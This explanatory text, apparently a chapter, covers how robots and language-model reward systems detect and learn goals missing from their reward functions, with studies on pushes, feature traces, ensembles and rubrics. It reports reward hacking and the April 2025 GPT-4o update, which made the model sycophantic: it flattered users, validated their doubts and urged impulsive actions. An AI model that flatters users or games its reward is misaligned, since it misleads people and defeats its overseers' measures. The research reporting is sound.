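Suppose the coffee robot is considering two goals, keeping the cup low and keeping it clear of the laptop. Its owner pushes the arm because the cup is about to pass over her cat, and the robot has no feature for cats. The push makes little sense under either goal. Its probability is 0.02 if she wants the cup low and 0.01 if she wants it clear of the laptop. If the robot began with equal belief in both, Bayes' rule gives:

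P(low | push) = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.01) = 67%

The division removes the evidence that something is wrong. Likelihoods of 0.40 and 0.20 would also have given 67 percent, though both goals would then have explained the push fairly well. More pushes away from the cat make the error worse, because each one doubles the robot's odds that she wants the cup low. The robot's probability for that goal reaches 97 percent after five pushes and 99.9 percent after ten.

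### Inferring reliability along with the goal

It helps to compare these likelihoods with chance. If the owner could have pushed the arm in 20 ways, a random push has a probability of 0.05, so both goals explain her push worse than randomness does. Bobu and colleagues built this comparison into learning from pushes in 2018. Two years later, Bobu and colleagues extended the method to demonstrations. The robot treats the rationality coefficient β as a second unknown and updates its belief in every combination of goal and β:

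b′(r, β) = P(feedback | r, β) · b(r, β) / Σ P(feedback | r′, β′) · b(r′, β′)

The sum runs over all the combinations. The table continues the example, with the simplification that β is either 0 (random pushes) or 1.

| Pushes away from the cat | Belief in "low", β fixed at 1 | Belief in "low", β inferred | Belief that β is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 77% |
| 5 | 97% | 50% | 99.5% |
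| 10 | 99.9% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

The robot that infers β ends up undecided between the goals and almost certain that neither explains the pushes. It raises a flag when the most probable β is below a threshold under every goal. This works only if all the candidate weights have the same overall size. Otherwise the robot could explain random-looking behaviour with tiny weights, and β would stay high.

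The designer decides what the system does after it flags feedback. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot sharing a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while one that receives only occasional corrections could ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring it keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson but leaves the problem that prompted the correction unsolved.

### Testing the idea on demonstrations

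Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf, across a laptop, to just above a table. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. It considered 19 combinations of weights and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right goal. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a goal for which the robot had no feature, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all 19 goals at the lowest values of β.

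Two other tests exposed weaknesses. In one, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal concerned the laptop. In the other, people had to keep the cup close to the table, a goal the robot had a feature for. The best path by that measure drops straight to the table and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore looked noisy and didn't clearly favour one goal, though all 12 together identified the right one. So the check can fail to detect that a goal is missing, and can also give low confidence to a goal the robot already has. Bobu and colleagues plotted the robot's beliefs to show these results but gave no significance tests for them.

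### Wasted effort in a push

A robot has no time to update every combination of goal and β while someone is holding its arm. The 2018 method instead looks for wasted effort. The robot works out the smallest push, u*, that would have changed its known features as much as the real push, u, did. It then estimates:

β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

Here k is the number of joints the person can act on, and λ sets how much people are assumed to mind effort. Suppose k = 7, λ = 1 and the robot's only feature is height. If the owner pushes 5 units down and 1 unit sideways, only the sideways part is wasted, and β̂ is 7 / (2 × 1) = 3.5. If she pushes 1 unit down and 5 sideways, β̂ is 7 / (2 × 25) = 0.14, which suggests that she wasn't trying to change the height.

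The robot then changes its weights as in the method of Bajcsy and colleagues, with one extra factor, p:

new weights = old weights + α · p · [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

p = G₁ / (G₁ + G₀)

G₁ is the probability, given β̂, that the push concerned a known feature, multiplied by how well the new weights explain the features of the bent path. G₀ is the probability that it didn't, multiplied by how likely random variation around the planned path is to produce those features. When p is 1, the rule is the ordinary one. In the earlier laptop example, one push changed the weight on closeness by −1.5, but if p were 0.1, the change would be only −0.15.

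To compare β̂ for known and unknown features, Bobu and colleagues recorded twelve people pushing the arm to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. They then varied which features the robot knew, so the same push could be about a known feature in one analysis and an unknown one in another. β̂ was significantly higher for known features (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), but by a standard conversion that difference accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in β̂. Estimates for unknown features clustered near zero, while those for known features ranged widely. A low estimate is therefore weaker evidence that a feature is unknown than a high estimate is that it is known, because a clumsy push about a known feature can also produce a low estimate.

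In the user study, twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. Each person tried both a robot that estimated β and one that kept it fixed.

| Effect of estimating β | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, measured as the gap between the features of its path and the ideal path | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) | Lower (p = 0.001) |
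| How far its weights wandered during learning | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) | Less (p = 0.0025) |

By the same conversion, the choice of method accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in regret across all tasks (F(1,187) = 7.8) and 29 percent of the variation in how far the weights moved (F(1,187) = 76.43). Participants reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β (p = 0.0046). They didn't rate that robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted or at understanding them, probably because neither robot could learn to correct something it had no feature for.

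### When a missing goal looks like noise

A low β can mean that a goal is missing from the robot's hypothesis space, that the person is clumsy, or that the formula for how people choose is wrong. Bobu and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong formula. They consider it a bigger limitation that the method can fail to detect a missing goal. If the hypothesis space is rich, some goal in it will explain almost any single piece of feedback reasonably well, and the robot will treat whatever that goal doesn't explain as slight noise.

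In the coffee example, the owner prefers route B (around the laptop) to route C (around it but slightly higher), and C to route A (over the laptop). A robot that can represent only height can explain her choice of C over A as a preference for holding the cup high. Her choice of B over C contradicts that explanation, and the β that best fits both answers is 0.

If the robot has a richer hypothesis space, in which every route can have its own score, it can score B at 3, C at 2 and A at 1. These scores fit both answers, so β stays high and nothing seems to be missing. The error appears only when the laptop moves and the owner ranks the same three routes differently. Bobu and colleagues therefore call for large, varied sets of feedback and more research on how to ask for them. In this example, the feedback has to cover different laptop positions, which the designer may not have thought to include.

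Repeating questions could help distinguish a missing goal from carelessness. Suppose the height-only robot asks about each pair ten times, and the owner always chooses C over A and B over C. If she were answering at random, the chance of ten identical answers to each question would be about 1 in 260,000. Consistent answers that no available goal explains are better evidence of a missing goal than a low β. They aren't proof, because a misleading camera angle could also cause someone to make the same mistake every time. Real answers will also be less consistent, since people often change their minds when they repeat a comparison.

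### Which channels expose the problem soonest

If a robot scores routes with a weighted sum of known features and allows weights of either sign, it can detect feedback about a goal it cannot represent only from a pattern of answers, not from a single comparison. If the two routes differ in a known feature, some choice of weights explains either answer. If they don't, every goal it can represent makes both answers equally likely, so neither is surprising.

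To recognise from scores that feedback is about a goal it cannot represent, a system needs scores for at least two trajectories. The height-only robot must predict the same mark for routes A and B because they are equally high, so marks of 2 and 9 would be suspicious. A 2 alone might just mean that the owner is a strict marker.

A demonstration alone can reveal that a person has a goal the robot cannot represent, because the person chose one path over many others. The robot in the 2020 study compared each demonstration with a sample of 1,500 other paths. If the demonstrated path does badly against them under every goal the robot can represent, the person either was careless or wanted something else. A push is harder to interpret because some weight can always explain the resulting change in features, so the robot has to rely on whether the person used more effort than that change required.

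Bobu and colleagues expect their approach to work for other kinds of feedback, but they tested only demonstrations and pushes. The comparison with scores follows from the choice model, and nobody has yet confirmed it in an experiment with people.

### Disagreement between reward models

Reward models for language models are harder to check because they have no list of features. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, point out that a standard reward model gives each answer one score and no estimate of its own uncertainty. A common remedy is an ensemble, which is a group of reward models that developers train on the same comparisons from different random starting points. They can then lower the score of any answer on which the models disagree:

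adjusted score = average score − c · variance of the scores

Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2. The average is 1.2 and the variance is about 2.8, so with c = 0.5 the adjusted score is −0.2. An answer that all ten models score at 1 would have a higher adjusted score.

This can work when the labels fit more than one goal. If accurate replies in the training data were always longer, some models might learn to reward accuracy and others length, and they would disagree about a long, false reply. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that discounting uncertain rewards cut reward hacking (scoring well without doing what people want) by 93.6 percent in grid worlds.

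The warning fails when all the models make the same mistake. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores from inside an ensemble can't reveal a shared error. If five models all score a letter 8 out of 10, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 3 for a fault that all five ignore.

They also show how the warning weakens as the models' errors become more alike. The table applies their formulas to five models, each with an error variance of 1.

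| Correlation between the models' errors | Error variance of the average score | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

The members of an ensemble disagree least where their average is least reliable. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly finds that a large ensemble approaches the true reward if its members are unbiased, but that real reward models "herd toward the same flawed preferences".

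Ensembles still have some value. Afrin and Shihab used reward models to choose among up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems, whose answers they could check. Five models together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models, and overrated their choices less. Penalising disagreement among the models worked no better than simply averaging their scores. The model writing the answers got only 3 percent right, which limited how large a difference the test could show.

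### More labels, less doubt

A reward model can also treat the effect of a missing criterion as noise in the labels. Suppose labellers can click the links in an answer and prefer answers whose links work, but the reward model receives only the text, which doesn't show which links are broken. When two answers are otherwise equal, the labels then appear random. Every model in the ensemble learns to predict a 50 percent chance that either answer is preferred, and more labels make the models agree more closely. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls such information hidden context and shows that ordinary preference learning averages over it to produce a single ranking.

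Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate a related failure in a simple curve-fitting problem. An ensemble of ten networks failed to fit a complicated stretch of the curve, even though such networks can in principle represent it. The data there had almost no noise, but the networks' noise estimates included their own error, and their disagreement stayed low because they all made similar errors. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating these uncertainty estimates as lower bounds and checking for systematic error separately, with held-out data or expert judgement.

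*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and finds that none is consistently best. By its definition, this uncertainty comes from having limited human feedback, so more feedback should reduce it. But a criterion can still be missing from the reward model however many labels people provide. Two of the methods add one or more small scoring layers to a single fixed language model. If that model's internal representation of an answer omits some quality, no scoring layer can respond to it, and several layers will agree despite the omission.

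Disagreement may be useful only in situations close to familiar ones, even for errors it can detect. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studies models that predict what will happen next in a physical scene. Disagreement identified the worst predictions fairly well one step ahead, but its rank correlation with the actual error fell from 0.56 at one step to 0.22 by the fifteenth. Reward models may behave differently.

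Bobu and colleagues deliberately removed known features from the robot to see whether its uncertainty rose. Neither *RewardUQ* nor Afrin and Shihab's study did the same with a known criterion. Developers could run that test by training reward models on labels that depend on a quality hidden from the models.

Outside a test like that, developers need a check that doesn't share the ensemble's mistakes. In mathematics they can compare answers with the known solution. For open-ended writing they often rely on another model, which may have its own blind spots. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside models from different families and found that the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

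## Which channels can add a missing goal

When the coffee robot flags a push that it can't explain, its owner still has to communicate her real goal. How hard this is depends on what the robot lacks. It may have no concept of the thing she cares about, it may have the concept but not use it in its reward function, or its reward function may include the concept with a weight of zero. The table shows these gaps for the robot and for the assistant that wrote to the tenant's landlord.

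| Gap | Coffee robot | Letter-writing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | Nothing in the robot tracks how far the cup is from the laptop | It can't recognise the tone that the tenant's neighbours use with the landlord |
| Unconnected concept | Its camera software labels laptops, but its reward function doesn't use the labels | It can explain what a legal threat is, but its checklist for good letters omits threats |
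| Unweighted concept | Its reward function includes closeness to the laptop, with a weight of 0 | Its checklist includes threats, but they don't affect the total score |

An unweighted concept is already in the hypothesis space, so any channel that changes weights can give it one. In the earlier example, one push moved the weight on closeness to the laptop from 0 to −1.5. Newer methods ask people better-targeted questions. When people compare trajectories, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs their attention to features that their earlier input left uncertain. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, asking for demonstrations of named, neglected features recovered the reward better than asking at random. Both methods choose among features that the robot can already compute, so they can't add one it lacks.

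### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

Bobu and colleagues designed the outward arm movements described earlier as a channel for missing concepts. In each movement, which they call a feature trace, the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong to a place where it is weak. She doesn't have to give any numbers. She also isn't demonstrating the task, since the trace starts over the laptop, which a good demonstration would avoid.

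The robot treats the feature as falling steadily along the trace, so it ranks each position above every later one. A trace with m positions therefore gives m(m − 1)/2 ordered pairs. The researchers' traces averaged 39 positions, which makes 741 pairs, and ten traces give 7,410. The robot adds 90 ties, because all ten starting points should have the same high value and all ten end points the same low one. It then trains a small neural network to fit the pairs. It uses the same comparison formula as reward models, but here the score measures how strongly a position expresses the feature, not how good the position is. Because the formula works with probabilities, a slight wobble in the person's hand has little effect.

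The 741 pairs hold far fewer than 741 bits because they all follow from one ordering of 39 positions, which can carry at most log₂ 39!, or about 154 bits. Still, the whole ordering concerns one feature, whereas a demonstration mixes all the features together.

Once the robot has learned the missing feature from the traces, it adds the feature to the reward function with a weight of 0. It then uses the original push to set the weight.

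The researchers compared this with learning from demonstrations on a real robot arm with seven joints. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third: closeness to the laptop, distance from the table, or distance from a person. The demonstration method trained a neural network on full demonstrations and was also given the two features the robot already had. An expert chose the demonstrations to be informative, and they contained more positions than the traces, 61 on average.

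With up to ten traces or demonstrations, the reward learned from traces was closer to the true reward at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). Its error fell steadily as traces were added, while extra demonstrations brought no clear improvement. The robot's paths were also better with traces (p = 0.0001). By the conversion used earlier for pushes, the choice of method accounts for about 36 percent of the variation in reward error but only 2 percent of the variation in path quality.

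Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught three features to a simulated arm, which they dragged with a cursor. Their features were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. Rewards built on the participants' features still beat the expert's demonstrations on the real arm (p < 0.0001), although an expert supplied the pushes that set the weights. The researchers had told participants which feature to teach, but someone who has just pushed a robot arm away in alarm may find it harder to work out which feature she had in mind. A feature such as comfort may also be too abstract to trace at all.

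*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. People teach the features one at a time and then give demonstrations, from which the robot learns how to combine them. This usually worked better than learning everything from demonstrations, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

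### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A trace can be ambiguous too. If a harmless cup stands beside the laptop, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other, so the trace doesn't show which one the person wants the arm to avoid. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, suggest holding the robot's path fixed and letting the person rearrange the objects until the path is acceptable. If she moves only the laptop, only the laptop can explain the change. Some preferences need this channel, because no movement of the arm can show, for example, that the cup and the laptop should be further apart.

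In a test with a cup next to a laptop, none of four models could identify the relevant object from arm movements. When the traces moved the laptop instead, one model learned a feature close to the true one. That model had each object's type and its position relative to the robot's gripper. The network from the 2021 study, which lacked this information, couldn't connect the feature to the laptop. Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves, so they don't yet know whether people would think of moving the laptop.

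Both kinds of trace can build a feature only from what the robot senses. The arm in the 2021 study worked from 27 numbers for the positions of its joints and nearby objects, plus the gripper's orientation. If the owner's cat isn't among those objects, ten careful traces leading away from the sleeping cat will teach the robot to avoid that patch of desk, even after the cat moves to the windowsill. The owner can't fix this with any message until somebody gives the robot a way to detect cats.

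### Saying which parts of a demonstration matter

A robot that already tracks the laptop may only need to learn that the laptop matters. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". Their robot describes the scene with 19 numbers, which cover its gripper, the table, the laptop and a person. A language model reads the instruction and marks which of these numbers are relevant. Training then penalises the reward model for reacting to the others:

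penalty = Σ |R(scene with number j changed at random) − R(scene)|, over every irrelevant j

The penalty discourages the reward model from using numbers marked as irrelevant, but still lets it use them. This matters because the language model sometimes marks the wrong numbers. Deleting the marked numbers worked badly when the marks came from a language model.

In simulation, the robot needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that received the instruction only as an extra input, and it performed up to 15 percent better. Two experts then guided a real arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. In that experiment, regret was 44.8 percent lower than with the simpler method, or 59.4 percent lower when the marks were perfect.

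Demonstrations can in turn clarify language. "Stay away" doesn't name an object, so a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to identify what the person went around. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4 percent of the time. When the robot used the vague instruction alone, only 53 percent of the numbers marked relevant were relevant. This rose to 71 percent with the clarified instruction, close to the 79 percent for an instruction that was clear from the start.

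Every preference in these tests depended on objects whose positions the robot already had, so Masked IRL connects existing concepts without building new ones. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a method in which a language model also writes code for new features. When told "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds distance from the laptop as a feature, broadens it to cover other electronics, and drops features that no longer matter. The researchers argue that language is suited to choosing the features, while demonstrations are suited to weighting them.

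A robot can also have a concept that is too narrow. In small grid worlds, an older method that only added features scored a perfect 1.00 when adding one was enough, but 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening. FLEX can both add and broaden features, though its code requires the objects' locations and descriptions of their properties.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The training data of large language models covers most of the concepts that a user could name, so the models usually lack the connection or the weight. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release.

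OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released the new version. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the user data, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

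OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of written rules for how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and the company's primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the primary signal.

Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering reply loses 2 points on the primary signal and gains 3 from predicted thumbs ratings. If thumbs ratings make up a fifth of the total reward, flattery lowers the total by 1 point. If they make up half, flattery raises it by 0.5. Training then encourages flattery, although nobody has removed the rule against it. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

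OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it that could affect the decision to release. A larger user trial probably wouldn't have helped, because a trial that measures whether people like the answers will favour a model that flatters them.

This looks like a partial success for feedback in words. The testers hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. "Slightly off" works like a low β in a robot. It is a sign that the existing measures have missed something, but somebody still has to identify the missing feature. OpenAI gives no figures for how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so it is hard to say how much weight such remarks deserve. The company has since committed to blocking releases because of such remarks, even when the metrics look good.

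### Finding new criteria in comparisons

People who write criteria for good answers tend to list what an answer should include and overlook the ways it can go wrong. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, for a question about testing for carbon dioxide. The rubric awarded 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky, and an answer that added an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility also got full marks.

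Their method adds criteria during training. For each question, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria, each with a weight. One criterion was that the answer "avoids over-specification and over-enumeration". The table shows how a small model performed after training with different criteria.

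| Criteria used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Score on expert questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written rubric | 46.4% | 52.4% | 39.2 |
| The same, plus a fixed list of general criteria | 44.4% | 53.8% | 39.7 |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 51.1% | 40.9 |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from pairs of answers | 55.0% | 56.5% | 41.5 |

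Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the missing criteria can distort training:

error in an update ≤ G × total weight of the missing criteria

G depends on the model in training, not the rubric, so if criteria worth 5 points are missing and the method finds one worth 2, the bound falls by 40 percent. This reduction holds only if the new criterion is part of what people want. No person chose between the answers in these pairs or approved the new criteria, so the language model's judgment of what makes a good answer determined what was added to the rubric. The method is good at finding concepts that people left out, but it can't establish that people would have wanted them.

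In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from people's actual choices between pairs of answers. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks data down into a few recurring parts, on each of seven sets of comparisons. Each autoencoder found 32 ways in which the two answers in a pair tended to differ, and a language model gave each one a name, such as "uses emojis". About four of these features applied to any given pair. In predicting people's choices, a simple formula based on the features achieved 67 percent of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

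In one dataset, annotators had explained their choices. A language model judged that 60.4 percent of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared, versus 33.3 percent for randomly selected inactive features. Movva and colleagues also found over 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier method that used language models to compress comparisons into written principles.

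The preferences that people express in a dataset can differ from those it can measure, since a choice between two answers gives no evidence about a quality that both share. So the way developers generate the answers limits which goals the comparisons can add. In the PRISM dataset, 21 language models wrote the answers, which differed mainly in style, tone and whether they refused. In the Community Alignment dataset, a single model wrote four answers meant to reflect diverse values, which differed more in content.

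Comparisons can also attach the wrong concept to the goal. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability reduced an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points, apparently because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise it even where it is relevant.

Answers may also differ in ways that nobody cares about. *PReMISE* (2026) points out that the answers in many pairs can differ in length even though people choose the longer one only about half the time. Its method therefore keeps a discovered criterion only if the answers people chose usually score higher on it.

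In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct a system's inferences themselves. About 900 participants each made 20 choices, either in moral dilemmas or between films. A language model had prepared ten named dimensions for each type of choice, such as emotional depth for films. Describing the options by these dimensions predicted people's other choices better than using ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. After each choice, some participants could see and change what the system had inferred about three of the dimensions.

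| Further change in accuracy, in percentage points | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Participants could remove wrong inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Participants could choose a level, from "skip" to "love" | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The edits helped most when the system had seen few choices. Participants who removed inferences about films strongly preferred the resulting summaries of their taste, even though the new summaries didn't predict their choices any better. People's approval of a description of their goals is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy. Nobody could add an eleventh dimension, so the edits could change weights but not introduce a goal missing from the list.

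### How far language can go

Language has an advantage when a goal rarely comes up. Suppose 2 in every 100 pairs of draft letters differ in whether they contain a legal threat. A thousand comparisons will then include about 20 that bear on threats. At the 0.36 bits per comparison calculated earlier, those 20 supply at most about 7 bits, and some of that information concerns other differences between the drafts. A person can instead introduce the criterion in eight words: "Never put legal threats in a first letter."

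But people can't put everything they want into words. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people were better at identifying the higher-quality outputs when they compared outputs directly than when they scored them against expert-written rubrics. Comparing also took less time, a median of 1.92 minutes against 4.73. The outputs tied on about three-quarters of the individual criteria, so the rubrics seem to have left out much of what distinguished them.

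Wrong written guidance can be worse than no guidance. In *RubricBench* (2026), two people judged 100 pairs of answers. They were right 92.0 percent of the time with rubrics written by people, but 61.0 percent with rubrics written by a language model. Guessing would be right about half the time.

These results count against asking people for a complete list of criteria in advance, but less against asking for a reason with each choice. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators chose the better of two research reports and explained the main reason in one to three sentences. They wrote no rubrics, and the researchers deliberately set no weights for the four qualities they asked annotators to consider. The choice can reflect things the annotator wouldn't have thought to mention.

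Comparisons can also supply weights for people who can't state them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this with one to eight comparisons per person. When no set of weights fits all of a person's answers, a criterion may be missing, though a careless answer could produce the same conflict.

A second difficulty is that a system can't act on a request without data about what the request describes. The Bonsai user who asked for local posts made a clear request, but the system had no location data. A reward model that receives only text can't act on "prefer answers whose links work" either. Language models have eased this problem because they can write a detector for a named feature, as in FLEX, but the detector still needs suitable data.

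Some concepts have no settled name, or have one that means something different to each person. A feature trace, for example, shows where "a comfortable distance" begins, which the phrase alone doesn't specify. Style is also hard to describe, and in the study of personalised emails, four examples worked better than a written prompt.

It may also be unnecessary to name the goal, because a large neural network can learn the relevant features from examples. Movva and colleagues provide good evidence for this. In comparisons from LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons that showed this pattern most strongly, then trained a reward model on the resulting dataset, which contained no explicit rule about safety. The model's accuracy on safety questions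 rose from 8.9 percent to 46.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent, with no loss on other subjects.

The researchers knew which labels to reverse only because their method had found and named the feature. The reward model also started from a language model trained on text about dangerous requests. A robot that learns from joint positions has no comparable pretraining. In the 2021 study, ten demonstrations weren't enough for the robot to learn a missing feature, though Mehta and Losey's network learned simple tasks from 20 pieces of mixed feedback without a feature list.

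More varied examples would help, but it is hard to vary something that nobody has thought of. A designer who knew to record demonstrations with the cat in different places would already know that the cat mattered. Language works better here because the owner can mention the cat when it first becomes a problem.

### Matching the channel to the gap

A developer can find out what a language model lacks before choosing a channel. Suppose the letter-writing assistant's reward model gives high scores to letters with legal threats. The developer can ask the underlying language model to pick out the threatening letters from a sample. If the model fails, it lacks the concept. If it succeeds, the developer can remove only the threats from the letters and check whether the reward model's scores change. If they don't, the concept is either unconnected or unweighted, and a brief round of training on pairs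 that differ only in threats may show which. The table shows what each channel can do about each gap.

| Channel | Missing concept | Unconnected concept | Unweighted concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, pushes and takeovers | Sometimes, with a flexible network and varied examples | The same, or sooner if words say what matters | Yes, if the person could have produced a different value of the feature |
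| Ratings and comparisons | Rarely, and only from large, varied sets | Yes, with a large network and options that differ in the feature | Yes, if the options differ in the feature |
| Critiques and typed requests | Only if software can build a detector from available data | Yes, often in one sentence | They give the direction but seldom the amount |
| Feature traces and moved objects | Yes, if the robot senses what the feature depends on | Yes, on the same condition | No, they need a push, demonstration or comparison as well |
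| Clicks and other implicit feedback | Rarely | Sometimes, with a large network | Yes, but they may favour what people do over what they endorse |

The size of the weight matters because a robot can penalize closeness to the laptop and still carry coffee over it. Suppose route A crosses the laptop on the owner's desk, and route C goes around it but is slightly higher. From "Stay away from the laptop", the robot learns that the weight on closeness is negative. If it sets that weight at −0.1 and the weight on height is −1, A scores −2.5 and C scores −3, so the robot takes A. If it sets the closeness weight at −1, A scores −7 and the robot takes C. The owner's instruction is consistent with both closeness weights, but if the owner compared the two routes and chose C, that would rule out −0.1.
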